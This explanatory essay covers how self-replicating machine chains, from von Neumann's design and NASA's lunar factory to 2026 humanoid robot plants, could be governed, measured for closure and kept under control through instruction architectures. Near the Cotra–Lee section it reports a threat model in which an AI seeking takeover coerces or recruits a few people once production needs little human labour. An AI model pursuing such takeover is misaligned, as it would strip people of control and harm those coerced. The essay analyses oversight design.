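# Governing machines that build machines from a single top-level controller

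## Machines that build machines and what a top-level controller is

A self-replicating system is a set of machines that can build a working copy of the whole set from supplied materials, parts, energy and instructions. The theory of such systems goes back to the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would have to contain to build another like itself. Engineers later applied the idea to designs for factories on the Moon, and in some plants today robots do part of the work of making robots. Here, a production chain means all the steps from raw material to finished robot, including making the machines that carry them out.

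Suppose a plant has ten robots that assemble robots. Half of the new robots go to customers, and the other half join the line and assemble more. After a few rounds, most of the robots at work are ones that other robots built. Can one controller at the top still decide what the plant builds, how much of it, and when it stops? Von Neumann's scheme is a good place to start, partly because its component called the controller does far less than the name suggests.

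### Von Neumann's constructor, copier, controller and tape

Von Neumann began with a contradiction in lectures that his colleague Arthur Burks later edited as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Organisms produce organisms as complicated as themselves, yet a machine tool is more complicated than the things people make with it. A machine that builds another machine seems to need a full description of its product and the equipment to act on that description, so each generation of machines should be simpler than the one before.

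To study the problem without the chemistry, von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, pictures the parts drifting on the surface of a lake. Burks used the notes and memories of people who heard von Neumann speak in 1948 to reconstruct eight kinds of part: four that produce or process signals, a rigid girder, an organ that welds, an organ that cuts, and a "muscle" that contracts. The machine identifies a part by testing it. For example, it can tell a signal organ from a girder because only the signal organ passes on a pulse. Burks named this the kinematic model because it deals with movement, contact and joining but leaves out force and energy.

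The self-reproducing machine has three working components and a tape:

- The constructor, A, takes a tape that describes any machine X and builds X.
- The copier, B, takes any tape and duplicates it, whatever the tape describes.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order, joins their products and releases them.
- The instruction tape, written φ(X), describes how to build X. It is itself a chain of girders, with a side girder at a joint standing for 1 and a bare joint for 0, so the machine can build tape from the same floating parts.

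Now let X be the machine A + B + C itself. In the order that von Neumann gave in his 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, C first has A build a second A + B + C from the tape. This new body has no tape yet. C then has B copy the tape, inserts the copy into the new body, and separates the two machines. Sayama, in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, gives the result as an equation. With D standing for A + B + C, it is:

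D + φ(D) → {D + φ(D)} + {D + φ(D)}

In the 1949 lectures, von Neumann put the copying first. The number of copies matters in this version because the constructor, A, uses up the tape it builds from. If the copier, B, leaves two tapes, A uses one, the offspring gets the other, and the parent has none. Burks pointed out in an editorial note that with three tapes, both machines end up with one. Starting from one machine, ten rounds leave eleven machines with two tapes, because only one machine at a time can reproduce, and 1,024 with three, because every machine can build again.

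A follows the marks on the tape as instructions, while B copies the same marks without interpreting them. If the machine could only follow the tape, the tape would need instructions for building itself, and those instructions would need instructions of their own, without end. Sceptics have often used this infinite regress to argue that no machine can reproduce. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history of self-replicators, identifies the double use of the tape as the feature that avoids the regress. Pesavento, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, kept the double use when he implemented a version of the design in software in 1995.

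Copying a tape is also much easier than copying a machine. A device can read a tape from one end to the other, but a machine's parts connect in every direction, so the device would have trouble keeping track of which ones it had already listed.

Each component is necessary. Without the tape, A has nothing to build. Without A, the machine accumulates descriptions but builds nothing from them. Without B, A can still build a body, but that body has no tape and so builds nothing. Without C, nothing starts A and B at the right moments, inserts the tape into the offspring or separates the offspring from its parent. Sayama also stresses that A must be able to build every part of A, B and C. If A can build many kinds of machine but no constructors, the machine cannot reproduce.

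### Why C is not a top-level controller

Von Neumann said that C "dominates" A and B, but by his own account C can only stimulate these two organs, tie things together and cut them loose, all inside one machine. Once released, the offspring runs under its own C, from its own tape. The scheme includes no channel through which the first C could give the second an order, count it or switch it off. After ten doublings there are 1,024 machines, each with its own controller, and all the controllers are equal in rank.

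A top-level controller is the one program, person or body whose orders every other controller in the chain must follow. Von Neumann's machine has none, so a designer who wants one has to add it. Von Neumann wanted to know what organization is enough for reproduction, and reproduction does not require anyone to manage the population.

In the self-replicating lunar factory design that NASA's 1980 study team describes in *Feasibility*, a parent factory commands its replicas until it has copied the command functions into them and handed over control. Each factory then runs its own daily work, but an outside party can override its command functions at any time. NASA's summary of the study, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), accordingly describes the factory as remotely controlled and reprogrammable. The override could make someone on Earth a top-level controller, but only if it reaches every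 factory and every factory obeys it, which copying the machines does not by itself guarantee.

### The basic terms in one small example

In *Theoretical Background*, the same NASA team invents a deliberately trivial replicator. A long row of identical industrial robots stands beside a conveyor belt. The first robot is complete, and each of the others is missing only a fuse. The first robot picks a fuse off the belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts to work. There are now two working robots instead of one, so in some sense the first has reproduced.

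A generation is one round of building, in which existing machines produce new ones. In the fuse row, each insertion is a generation, and each generation adds only one robot because a robot can reach only the next one along. In one of the NASA team's plans for the Moon, each factory builds three replicas at once, then stops replicating and makes useful products. Starting from one factory, three generations add 3, 9 and then 27 more, for a total of 40.

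Closure is the share of a system's parts, tasks or information that the system can supply for itself. The fuse row has zero closure on parts, since the robots do not make even the fuses. Its closure on tasks is barely higher, because the robots perform only the last step of assembly. On information, each robot needs only a short program for finding and fitting a fuse, while the manufacturer holds the robot's design.

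A vitamin part is a component that the system needs but cannot make, so it must come from outside. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain the term by comparing such parts to vitamin C, which humans have to eat but most other vertebrates make for themselves. For a lunar factory, the likely vitamins are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light and hard to make. Every component of the fuse robots is a vitamin.

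Von Neumann warned that if the elementary parts are too large, defining the problem makes it disappear. The fuse row is such a case, because nearly all the complexity is in the supplies. The NASA team suggested measuring a replicator's task by the length of the shortest program that could carry it out. They estimated this length at about a million bits for a version of von Neumann's machine that runs on a grid of simple cells, and at no more than roughly a trillion bits for a factory that starts from lunar soil. The claim that a system replicates itself therefore means little unless we know what the system starts from.

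A row of robots can have a top-level controller even if each robot also has a small controller of its own. For example, a supervising program might be able to order any of the robots to fit a fuse, wait or shut down. If they must all obey it, the program is the top-level controller, unless an operator can overrule it. In that case, the operator is the top-level controller.

A chain's degree of closure does not show whether anyone controls it. Freitas and Merkle count a system as self-replicating if it produces all of its own structure, whether people operate it by remote control or it runs itself. In their terms, a system has information closure if it can command every process it needs for its own construction. A system with that ability may still have to obey outside orders, as the NASA factory would.

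### Copying, making other machines, improving the design and making parts

The phrase "machines that build machines" covers at least four abilities, and a system can have some of them and lack the rest.

The same equipment can build a copy of itself or a different machine, because constructor A builds whatever its tape describes. Anyone who can change the tape can therefore change what the chain of machines builds without modifying the machines themselves. Von Neumann showed that if the tape also includes a description of another machine, F, the parent builds an F as well as reproducing. The NASA team described a more worrying case, in which a constructor follows a tape for a machine quite unlike itself and passes that tape on to the product, starting a line of descendants that do not resemble the original constructor. Viruses do something similar when they use a cell's machinery to make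 virus particles.

Some machines can make other products but cannot copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle put essentially all the industrial machinery of their day in this group. Such a factory may make thousands of robots, but its own capacity grows only when someone adds to it.

Copying alone does not improve a design, since an exact copy is no better than its parent. In von Neumann's scheme, designs change when something alters one element of the tape at random. If the altered part describes A, B or C, the offspring cannot reproduce. If it describes F, the machine still reproduces but makes a modified F from then on, and an inspector who checked only whether the offspring can reproduce would miss the change. Improvement requires either selection among such changes or an engineer who rewrites the tape on purpose, in which case the machines need no ability to improve anything themselves. Taylor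 and Dorin accordingly distinguish three kinds of machine: standard-replicators copy themselves, evo-replicators can also evolve, and maker-replicators can also manufacture other things. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, use the same three terms.

None of this covers the making of parts, which von Neumann avoided by assuming that an unlimited supply floated past. The NASA team's proposed development programme separates that ability from the others. In the first phase, a robot arm assembles a duplicate from supplied parts, copies its program into the duplicate and switches it on. The duplicate must then do the same, which the team called the Fertility Test. In the second phase, the arm also builds other objects. In the third, it receives only ingots, bars and sheets, so it must build machines that make parts, including their own. In the last, it receives only ore and soil.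 The team expected the third phase to be much harder than the first two, and the last to be the hardest. Improving the design is not a goal of any phase.

### Three senses of "govern"

Governing a chain like this can mean choosing its goals: which machines it builds, how many, and for what purpose. It can mean coordinating the work so that the right machine does each step at the right time with the right parts. Or it can mean being able to stop the work in one machine or in all of them.

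Different parties can hold these powers. In von Neumann's scheme, the author of the tape chooses the goal, and each C coordinates its own machine. Nobody can stop the population, and the supply of parts is unlimited, so a shortage never ends its growth. In the lunar design, planners choose the products and the limit of three replicas, each factory's master control coordinates the work, and the outside override can stop it. In the fuse row, a person who holds back the fuses can end the growth without understanding the robots or giving them orders. This is a weaker power than stopping the machines, because that person cannot switch off the robots already running.

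The three powers also require different amounts of work from whoever holds them. Coordination takes more work with every machine added, because each one has its own tasks and faults. A stop order can be the same short message for forty factories or forty thousand, although it has to reach all of them. Choosing goals may take one decision a year. A chain might therefore grow too large for a controller to schedule, even though that controller could still set its goals and shut it down. A top-level controller in the full sense holds all three powers, but it can leave nearly all of the scheduling to controllers below it, provided that they must follow any orders it gives.

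## Measuring how much of the production chain runs without people

To judge who controls a chain of machines, we first need to know which of its steps still depend on people or outside firms. The phrase "robots building robots" is too vague for this, because it can describe a plant where robots do nearly everything or one where they carry boxes to the people who do the assembly. An inventory of the steps can distinguish these cases.

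### How to score parts, tasks and instructions

Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on NASA's 1980 lunar factory study, ask whether a system can supply its own matter, energy and information. Under matter they include the work of shaping and joining it. Where people and robots share that work, it helps to score parts and tasks separately:

1. Draw a boundary around the chain. A motor factory next door is part of the chain if it lies inside the line and a supplier if it lies outside.
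2. List every part of the finished robot and of every machine that helps to make it, along with the raw materials and the power supply.
3. List every task, including carrying, testing, cleaning and repair.
4. List every instruction: drawings, control programs, schedules, and the decisions someone makes when a machine jams.
5. Next to each entry, write who or what supplies it: a machine in the chain, a person, or an outside firm.
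6. For parts, tasks and instructions separately, divide what the chain's own machines supply by the total.

The list of parts tends to grow as engineers work on it. If the chain cannot make a certain gear, they can add a gear-cutting machine, but that machine has parts too, and some of those may require further machines. According to Freitas and Zachary, the list stops growing only if each part requires, on average, less than one new part. If that average is r, a list that starts with 1,000 parts ends at 1,000/(1 − r), which is 2,000 parts if r is 0.5 and 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list keeps growing.

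A system needs to do more than make one example of a part. Freitas and Zachary ask whether it can make every kind of part, make enough of them, and make them fast enough.

The choice of unit can change the score completely. Take an invented robot that weighs 100 kg:

| Parts of one robot | Mass | Kinds of part | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame, limbs and covers | 70 kg | 40 | the chain |
| Motors and gears | 20 kg | 30 | the chain |
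| Wiring and screws | 5 kg | 30 | the chain |
| Bearings | 4 kg | 20 | outside firm |
| Chips and circuit boards | 1 kg | 80 | outside firm |

Closure, the share of a robot that the chain makes itself, is 95% by mass but 50% by kinds of part. If the chip supplier stops delivering, the chain can build only as many working robots as it has chips for, because output depends on whichever part runs out first and not on the average. With no chips in stock it can build none, and with chips for 500 robots it can build 500 more. Closure by mass is therefore a poor measure of independence, though it is a good guide to the cost of freight, which matters a great deal on the Moon.

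If machines do 380 of a plant's 400 tasks, 95% of the tasks are automated. But if every robot needs the other 20 tasks and only people can do them, the line stops when the staff go home. It is therefore useful to record how long the chain could run without each outside input, which might be six months for chips if the warehouse is full, and an hour for the technician who clears jams. Person-hours per finished robot are also useful, since one task may take a minute and another a day.

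Freitas and Zachary count information closure as only partial if the factory takes direction from computers or operators on Earth. A designer may want partial closure because it leaves some control with people outside the chain.

### NASA's lunar factory

The 1980 study applied this kind of accounting to an unbuilt factory. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the factory as a strawman, a concrete plan for others to criticize. A "seed" of about 100 tons lands on the Moon and unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Robots dig up the surrounding soil, a chemical plant extracts the elements, and other sections cast, cut and assemble parts under a roof of solar cells. After a year of setup, the seed makes 100 tons of its own components every year, enough for a second seed.

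Freitas and Zachary estimated that the seed would need about 1.7 megawatts of power. Its computers would need about 16 billion bits to run it, while a full description of the seed would take 272 billion.

The mass and the replication time were both trial values. The team chose 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much, and it chose one year for similar reasons. It assumed that a lunar factory would double in a year, then checked whether the machines, power and computing would be plausible in size.

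The growth plan rests on a further assumption. With simple doubling, the time in years to reach N seeds' worth of machinery is:

T = 1 + log₂N

The 1 stands for the set-up year. After ten years there would be 512 seeds' worth, making 51,200 tons a year. Freitas and Zachary's headline figures are much larger: about a million tons a year after ten years, and more than 4 billion after 18, roughly the annual industrial output of all humanity at the time. They get these from a faster rule:

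T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

This rule applies if every existing machine helps build the next one, so two seeds finish a third in half the time. Without that perfect cooperation, 18 years of simple doubling give about 13 million tons a year, about 300 times less than the rule gives.

Either rule also works only if closure is complete or imports grow as fast as the factory. At 95% closure by mass, a factory adding 4 billion tons of machinery a year would need 200 million tons a year from Earth, two million times the mass of the original seed.

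How much could the lunar factory supply for itself? Freitas and Zachary cite estimates of 90–96%, but those came from studies of space factories that did not replicate. For the lunar factory they calculated something narrower, namely whether the soil contains enough of each chemical element. Suppose that an element makes up a share O of the factory's mass and a share I of the soil, and that the chemical plant recovers a fraction E of it. One kilogram of factory then requires this many kilograms of soil to supply the element:

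Rₙ = O / (E × I)

If the robots dig only R kilograms, where R is less than Rₙ, they get R/Rₙ of what they need. Adding up the available mass of every element gives the closure for that amount of digging.

Freitas and Zachary tried three recipes, with E at 0.93 throughout. A factory made from 18 elements needed 45 kg of soil per kilogram of factory to reach 100% closure. One made from 28 elements, in the proportions of average American consumption without fuel, needed 1,631 kg, and one made from the 84 elements of American industry needed 2,984 kg. All three recipes passed 90% at somewhere between 2 and 14 kg. Freitas and Zachary concluded that a designer should either import the last 5–10% or match the factory's materials closely to the soil. This measure covers only whether the atoms are available, so a factory at 100% could have all the silicon it needs and still be unable to make a chip.

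### Ellery's designs and the machines that have copied themselves

Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, argues in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016) that a chip plant is infeasible as part of a self-replicating system because it costs around 10 billion dollars and uses about 30 complex physical and chemical processes. He instead replaces transistors with vacuum tubes, makes iron alloys the main metal, and swaps the general-purpose computer for small networks of artificial neurons that a 3D printer would make for each job. He thinks the only way to reach closure is to cut the variety of materials, parts and processes.

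Ellery cares most about the electric motor, because printers, lathes, pumps and rovers are largely arrangements of motors. His group tried to make a printable one, but a plastic version had too much friction, and a metal version turned with plenty of force but only about once a second. For a more conventional motor, the group printed the steel layers of the core, but the struts between them would let stray currents flow. A circuit of two artificial neurons steered a small robot around obstacles, though the group had not yet printed such a circuit.

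Ellery's chemistry also needs sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon, and he proposes using these imports to limit replication. He concludes that self-replicating machines are "within reach". This conclusion depends on what *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon* presents as a hypothesis, that printing in plastic, metal, glass and ceramic is enough for universal construction. The prototypes make the hypothesis more plausible but are far from a closed system.

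People have built machines that copy themselves, but only by supplying most of what the machines need. Freitas and Zachary cite examples from the late 1950s. When Lionel Penrose shook a tray of shaped blocks, a hooked pair made loose blocks hook together in the same way. Penrose supplied the finished blocks and the motion. On Homer Jacobson's model railway, a pair of cars directed other cars into a siding to form a second pair. Jacobson supplied complete cars, the track and the power.

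In 2005, Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built a robot out of four motorized cubes, and it assembled a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes. The robot did all of the assembly but made none of the parts. The experimenters placed new cubes within its reach, each already fitted with its own motor, electronics and program.

RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, can print the plastic parts for another RepRap but cannot put them together. According to Ellery's list, it also cannot make its metal rods, fasteners, motors, electronics or sensors. The Cornell robot would therefore rate far above RepRap in an audit that scored only assembly, and far below it in one that scored only parts.

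### Three robot factories in 2026

Robots were making robots commercially long before the current humanoids. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that the Japanese firm Fujitsu Fanuc announced in 1980, in which robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention". The plan included 100 supervisory staff. Over five years, the company expected the staff to double to 200 and annual output to rise from about $70 million to $300 million, which would roughly double output per worker.

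UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker, started production at a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, on September 12, 2026. The plant mainly makes the company's Walker S and Cruzr robots. According to the company statement in Global Times' *Robots building robots*, the plant can make 10,000 robots a year and one every ten minutes, and each robot is tested for more than four hours. Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* rightly treats both production rates as design targets, which the plant may not sustain. For comparison, UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026).

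Inside the plant, Cruzr robots stack and unstack boxes and load and carry materials. 张 and 刘 (2026), in *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台*, report that the robots use 3D vision to handle boxes that have shifted. They also describe an automated system that feeds and tightens the more than 2,000 screws, of over 50 types, in each robot. For final assembly, the plant uses robot arms that can work beside people, power-assisted manipulators, rotating worktables and driverless vehicles. Sözcü reports that human workers and specialized equipment still do much of the precision assembly. The robots the plant makes therefore mostly move materials, while people and other machines do most of the building.

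UBTECH and Siemens developed the software that coordinates all this, the Yanshee manufacturing operations management system. It schedules orders, sends out materials and monitors quality and stock. It also records each robot's parts, assembly settings and test results under the robot's serial number. The two companies also made a digital replica of the workshop so that engineers can try a new layout before they change the real one. Of the three powers of government, this is coordination. UBTECH's statement does not cover who can override the system or stop the line.

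Most of the inventory for Liuzhou would be blank. On parts, UBTECH's vice president Pang Jianxin told the Global Times that without China's supply chain, mass-producing complex components would be extremely difficult unless the company gave up its cost advantages completely. Sözcü lists batteries, motors, gearboxes, bearings, electronics and sensors among the parts this supply chain offers. On tasks, the company's announcement doesn't give the number of staff or the share of the work that robots do. On information, software schedules the work, but people wrote the software and designed the robots.

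XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, launched a production line for its IRON humanoid in early September 2026 and said that more than 80% of the line's core manufacturing processes are automated, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). The figure is hard to interpret without a list of the core processes. If XPeng leaves out wiring, repair or testing, for example, people could still do most of the work, measured in hours. An IRON walked off the line by itself at the launch, but XPeng did not reveal the line's current output or how much testing came before the walk, as Engadget's *XPENG's Iron humanoid robot walked out immediately after being assembled* points out.

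By late November, XPeng had set the start of mass production for January 2027. Faisal (2026) reports in *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* that the line is designed to produce one robot every two and a half minutes at full capacity. The first robots will work in XPeng's shops and industrial parks, where they will greet customers, guide visitors, carry out inspections and handle small items. None of these jobs involves building more IRONs, so the first robots will not add to the line's capacity.

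Agile Robots, a German company, makes humanoids in Fürstenfeldbruck, near Munich. People do the final assembly there, according to Ciupek (2026), in *GTC in Berlin*, although the titles of two reports on the company describe robots building robots: Christa (2026), *Wo hierzulande Roboter Roboter bauen*, and Koetsier (2026), *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots*. Christa found that the main bottleneck was training data for the robots, more than the AI models themselves, and better machine tools would not supply that data.

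Agile Robots has not disclosed what share of its production work robots do. Its software platform, AgileCore, is supposed to link its humanoids, robot arms and driverless vehicles into one production system, according to PCtipp's *Agile Robots produziert humanoiden Roboter Agile ONE in Deutschland*. When the company announced production in Fürstenfeldbruck, it gave no planned volume or staff numbers, according to Industriemagazin's *Roboter-Offensive aus Bayern*. It has since said that it plans to make up to 2,000 small humanoids in 2027 in a partnership with Nvidia, mainly for universities and corporate laboratories, as Reuters' *Germany’s Agile to make up to 2,000 humanoid robots with Nvidia* (2026) reports.

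### Why ten minutes is not a doubling time

At one robot every ten minutes, the Liuzhou plant could build its annual target of 10,000 robots in about 1,667 hours, or about 208 eight-hour shifts, so one shift a day would be enough. If it kept up that pace day and night all year, it would make more than 50,000.

The plant can produce a robot every ten minutes, even though each needs four hours of testing, because it can test many at once. Six robots arrive every hour and each stays for four hours, so about 24 are under test at a time, or slightly more if tests run over. The plant might need fewer test bays if they run all night. A single eight-hour shift produces 48 robots, which need 192 hours of testing, and eight bays running around the clock could provide that.

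Doubling time is the time in which the number of machines, or their output, doubles. Ten minutes is only the gap between one finished robot and the next. At that rate, a plant with 100 working robots finishes another 100 in under 17 hours, but it makes no more robots next week than this week. The new robots may go to customers, and even if they stay, an extra robot that carries boxes does not speed up the screw-tightening stations. The four hours of testing delay each robot once, so shortening the test would get each robot out sooner but would not make the number of robots or their output double.

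To calculate a doubling time, we would need to know how much the robots add to their own production. Suppose each working robot accounts for k new robots a year, a share f of the new robots stays to build more, and a fraction d of the working robots wears out each year. If parts and other equipment keep pace, the workforce grows at a rate of f × k − d, and for steady growth:

doubling time = 0.693 / (f × k − d)

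With k = 2, f = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the number of robots doubles in a little over ten months. If only a tenth of the new robots stay (f = 0.1), the growth rate is zero, however many robots leave the factory. UBTECH's announcement does not give values for k, f or d.

NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes* reproduces a post in which UBTECH says it went from 1,000 to 10,000 units in less than nine months. A tenfold rise is about 3.3 doublings, or one every 2.7 months. But this rise came from a new plant that UBTECH built with Siemens' help and that draws on outside suppliers, so it measures how fast a company can expand rather than how fast robots can build more robots.

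### Cotra and Lee on machines that need no people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when a production chain could run with no people at all. Cotra works at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Lee writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Cotra's strict test is whether AI systems, together with their mines, factories, power plants and robots, could keep increasing their own population if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10–20%.

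Much of the disagreement is about what limits robots. Cotra suspects that it is mostly their cognitive abilities, which AI companies are improving quickly. If she is right, better software could make existing robot bodies much more useful. Lee doubts that those bodies are good enough. Human hands have fine touch and control that robots lack, and a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He agrees that output and costs become fairly predictable once mass production starts, but he thinks reliability does not. His example is Waymo's self-driving cars, which handled 99% of cases years before they could handle nearly all of them.

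Lee also expects the last few tasks to keep people in the chain for a long time. It is often cheaper to use a specialized robot for most of a job and have a person bring it parts or fix it. Those people also have to be in the right places, such as a particular mine in Chile. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will take over these remaining tasks at around the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together.

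Production also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if every worker in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have strong financial reasons to train AI on what those workers know, and that capable systems could work out much of the rest by trial and error. She also says very advanced AI could do without humanoid robots by designing small, partly biological machines that replicate. Lee agrees this is possible but thinks it might take decades to develop.

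Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch. Cotra wants to see how fast robot hands improve, how many humanoids manufacturers make, and how many tasks machines take over in chipmaking and power generation. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, she would push back her forecast for the robot route. Lee would watch the number of humanoids and what they can do, but especially their cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in their numbers would count against his view even if the robots were mediocre. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still made few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people remain essential.

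The factories of 2026 give both of them some support. According to Gasgoo, UBTECH's sales of full-size robots in the first half of the year were about 20 times those of a year earlier, the kind of rise Lee said would shift his view. In Liuzhou, robots also carry materials to other machines, a job he expected people to keep. But the plant still combines specialized equipment with human workers, as he predicted, and the Cruzr robots that carry the materials run on wheels. The announcements from Liuzhou do not include repair costs or working lifetimes, the evidence that matters most to his argument.

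Cotra's most useful proposal for an auditor is to map the whole production chain behind AI, count the people it needs, and track that number over time. A count is more informative than a percentage, because a chain that is 99% automated may still need millions of people. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions. Cotra and Lee also discuss a halfway stage in which AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do the remaining physical work. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but that it would take far more than the thousand people Cotra suggests. Cotra thinks the danger begins well before the count reaches zero, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI trying to take over might need help from only a small group of people, willing or coerced.

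## Deciding where building instructions are kept and catching copying errors

A designer who wants to keep some control outside the machines often starts with the instructions, because they weigh nothing and are easy to change. Each machine can carry the full description of what to build, receive it step by step from a central source, or fetch a copy from a machine one level above. The choice affects who can change what the chain builds and how far a mistake spreads.

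### Instructions carried on board

With on-board instructions, each machine carries a full building description and copies it into each machine it builds. The new machine then needs no outside instructions. Von Neumann's machine stores its description on a tape and copies the tape into each new machine. Merkle (1996), in *Nanotechnology and Medicine*, calls von Neumann's design the ancestor of later proposals.

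Freitas and Merkle list other systems that carry their full plans: designs for NASA's lunar factory, Eric Drexler's 1986 proposal for a molecular assembler (a machine that would build objects from individual atoms and molecules), and all living things. They also note that a system can manufacture things without carrying its full plans. The NASA team could imagine a lunar factory whose computer only relayed orders from workers on Earth. A parent can also give its copies only part of what it has, as in a 1982 NASA model where the copies do not receive the supervisory programs.

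### Merkle's broadcast architecture

In a broadcast architecture, machines receive building instructions from outside and do not store them. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, worked out a version for molecular assemblers in 1992, the year in which Drexler also proposed replacing stored instructions with broadcast ones. Freitas and Merkle explain how a machine with no memory can replicate in this way:

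1. A central source transmits the building instructions one at a time.
2. A remote-controlled arm follows them and assembles a second arm like itself.
3. The source repeats the sequence. Both arms now receive it, and each builds another.
4. When there are enough arms, the source transmits a different sequence, and the whole population builds a product instead.

Merkle called his constructors "gutless wonders" because they can barely interpret an order such as moving an arm one nanometre to the left. According to Freitas and Merkle, his first design of 1992 gave each assembler a computer and enough memory to keep it working between broadcasts, but by the end of the year he had moved the computing into one large central machine. The amount of memory matters for control because a machine can keep working from stored instructions after the broadcast stops. One that holds an hour's instructions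 may work for another hour.

Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, estimates how many instructions a simple arm of this kind would have to receive to copy itself. The arm and its receiver contain about 10 million atoms, and placing each one takes about 10,000 instructions, so a copy takes 100 billion. At a million instructions per second, that is 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Since every arm can follow the same broadcast, a million arms need no more transmission than one. Sixty generations would take about 69 days and produce a billion billion arms.

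This works only if all the arms do the same thing at the same moment. Factory robots run into shifted boxes and jammed screws at different times, so each would need either its own stream of instructions or enough onboard software to cope. Hall suggests reducing the volume of instructions by designing parts that guide themselves into place. For example, an arm could hold a bolt against a threaded hole, and the bolt would screw itself in. But this relies on forces between molecules, so a full-sized factory could not use it.

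Freitas and Merkle list three advantages of the broadcast architecture. The replicating machine can be smaller and simpler, an operator can quickly switch it to a new product, and it is "inherently safe" because it cannot work by itself. They define "inherently safe" strictly. The design must make it impossible for the replicator to survive mutation or to evolve, and the replicator must not compete with living things for resources.

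Freitas and Merkle argue that safety comes from being able to physically separate a machine, biological or not, from something it needs, such as information or a vitamin part. A living cell carries its own DNA, but its ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, work from messenger molecules sent out by the nucleus. If something blocks the messengers, the cell stops making proteins and stops replicating. In one experiment they cite, a blocking molecule cut production of a single protein by 98%. The remaining 2% would matter to an operator because partially blocking machines that multiply may slow their growth without ending it.

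A chain can depend on several such things at once. Freitas and Merkle describe a scheme from the company Zyvex in which tiny robot arms assemble more arms but need outside control signals, power and ready-made parts. Cutting off any of these would stop the assembly.

The argument fails if the machines can get the missing resource somewhere else. Merkle's constructors have no room to store the plan, but a factory robot has plenty. Sitaker (2016), in *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, remarks that worrying about memory might seem quaint when the chip in a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, comes with a gigabyte of it. NASA's full description of its lunar seed is 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory card. For large robots, then, someone has to enforce a rule that keeps the plan out of the machines. Robots that obey broadcasts also need a way to recognize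 the authorized transmitter, or anyone with a stronger signal could take them over.

### Where control sits and what maintains it

Freitas and Merkle sort a replicator designer's choices into 137 properties, grouped in 12 dimensions. Under replication control, they ask whether control sits on board the machine or outside it. They ask separately how many sources of control there are, because a machine run entirely on outside orders could still take them from several transmitters. They accept that local control is more robust and easier to scale up, but think a single source is probably better for safety.

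Under replication information, Freitas and Merkle ask whether the instructions are stored in the machine permanently or only temporarily, and whether the machine can read them without help. For instance, a robot might carry its whole description in encrypted form and receive the key to one block at a time. This would need far less transmission than broadcasting the full description, but anyone who obtained all the keys could read the complete plan from any robot.

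Freitas and Merkle also classify replicators by how they maintain their control information, a distinction they take from the biologist Eörs Szathmáry. In a storage-based system, such as a gene or von Neumann's tape, nearly all sequences are equally stable and the same mechanism copies every one, so it copies an altered tape as faithfully as a correct one. An attractor-based system relies on its dynamics instead of a stored sequence. After a disturbance it returns to the same state, much as a ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Some membrane bubbles replicate in this way.

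Szathmáry held that attractor-based systems can pass on only a limited number of variants, which would seem to make them more predictable. Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, objected that offspring might settle into a different state from their parents. In any case, a production chain has to build whatever its engineers design, so it needs stored instructions, and errors in those instructions remain until they are detected.

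### Instructions fetched from the level above

*Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check*, a forum post, proposes that self-replicating machines should never copy their own instructions. They would download them instead:

1. A newly built machine starts out with no instructions.
2. It gets them from a "master" machine, which holds a master copy in a different format. The master copy might be a program whose output is an ordinary copy.
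3. A new master gets its master copy from a larger, second-order master, whose own copy has yet another format.
4. The same rule applies at each level up to the top.

No copy can produce another at its own level, so an altered copy cannot perpetuate itself. To spread, an alteration would have to create a new way of copying instructions. The author thought this less likely than an alteration that merely disables a check.

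One commenter objected that the hierarchy just moves the problem up a level, because the masters could also mutate or run out of control. The author answered that the machines near the top would be fewer and bigger, so easier to control or destroy, but conceded that an error at the top would still be a serious problem.

Sitaker describes a way to divide instructions by type of machine instead of by rank. Robots of types A and B are each good at building the other type but not their own. Growth can become exponential only if both building programs and all the materials are present together. An operator could therefore keep the two programs in different places and release one at a time.

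The next table compares how on-board, broadcast and fetched instructions respond to three kinds of failure.

| | On board | Broadcast | Fetched from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link fails | Machines go on replicating | Building stops once any stored instructions run out | Loaded machines go on building, but the new machines stay blank |
| The source is wrong | The first machine passes the mistake to all its descendants | Every machine makes the same mistake at the same time | Every machine below the wrong copy gets the mistake |
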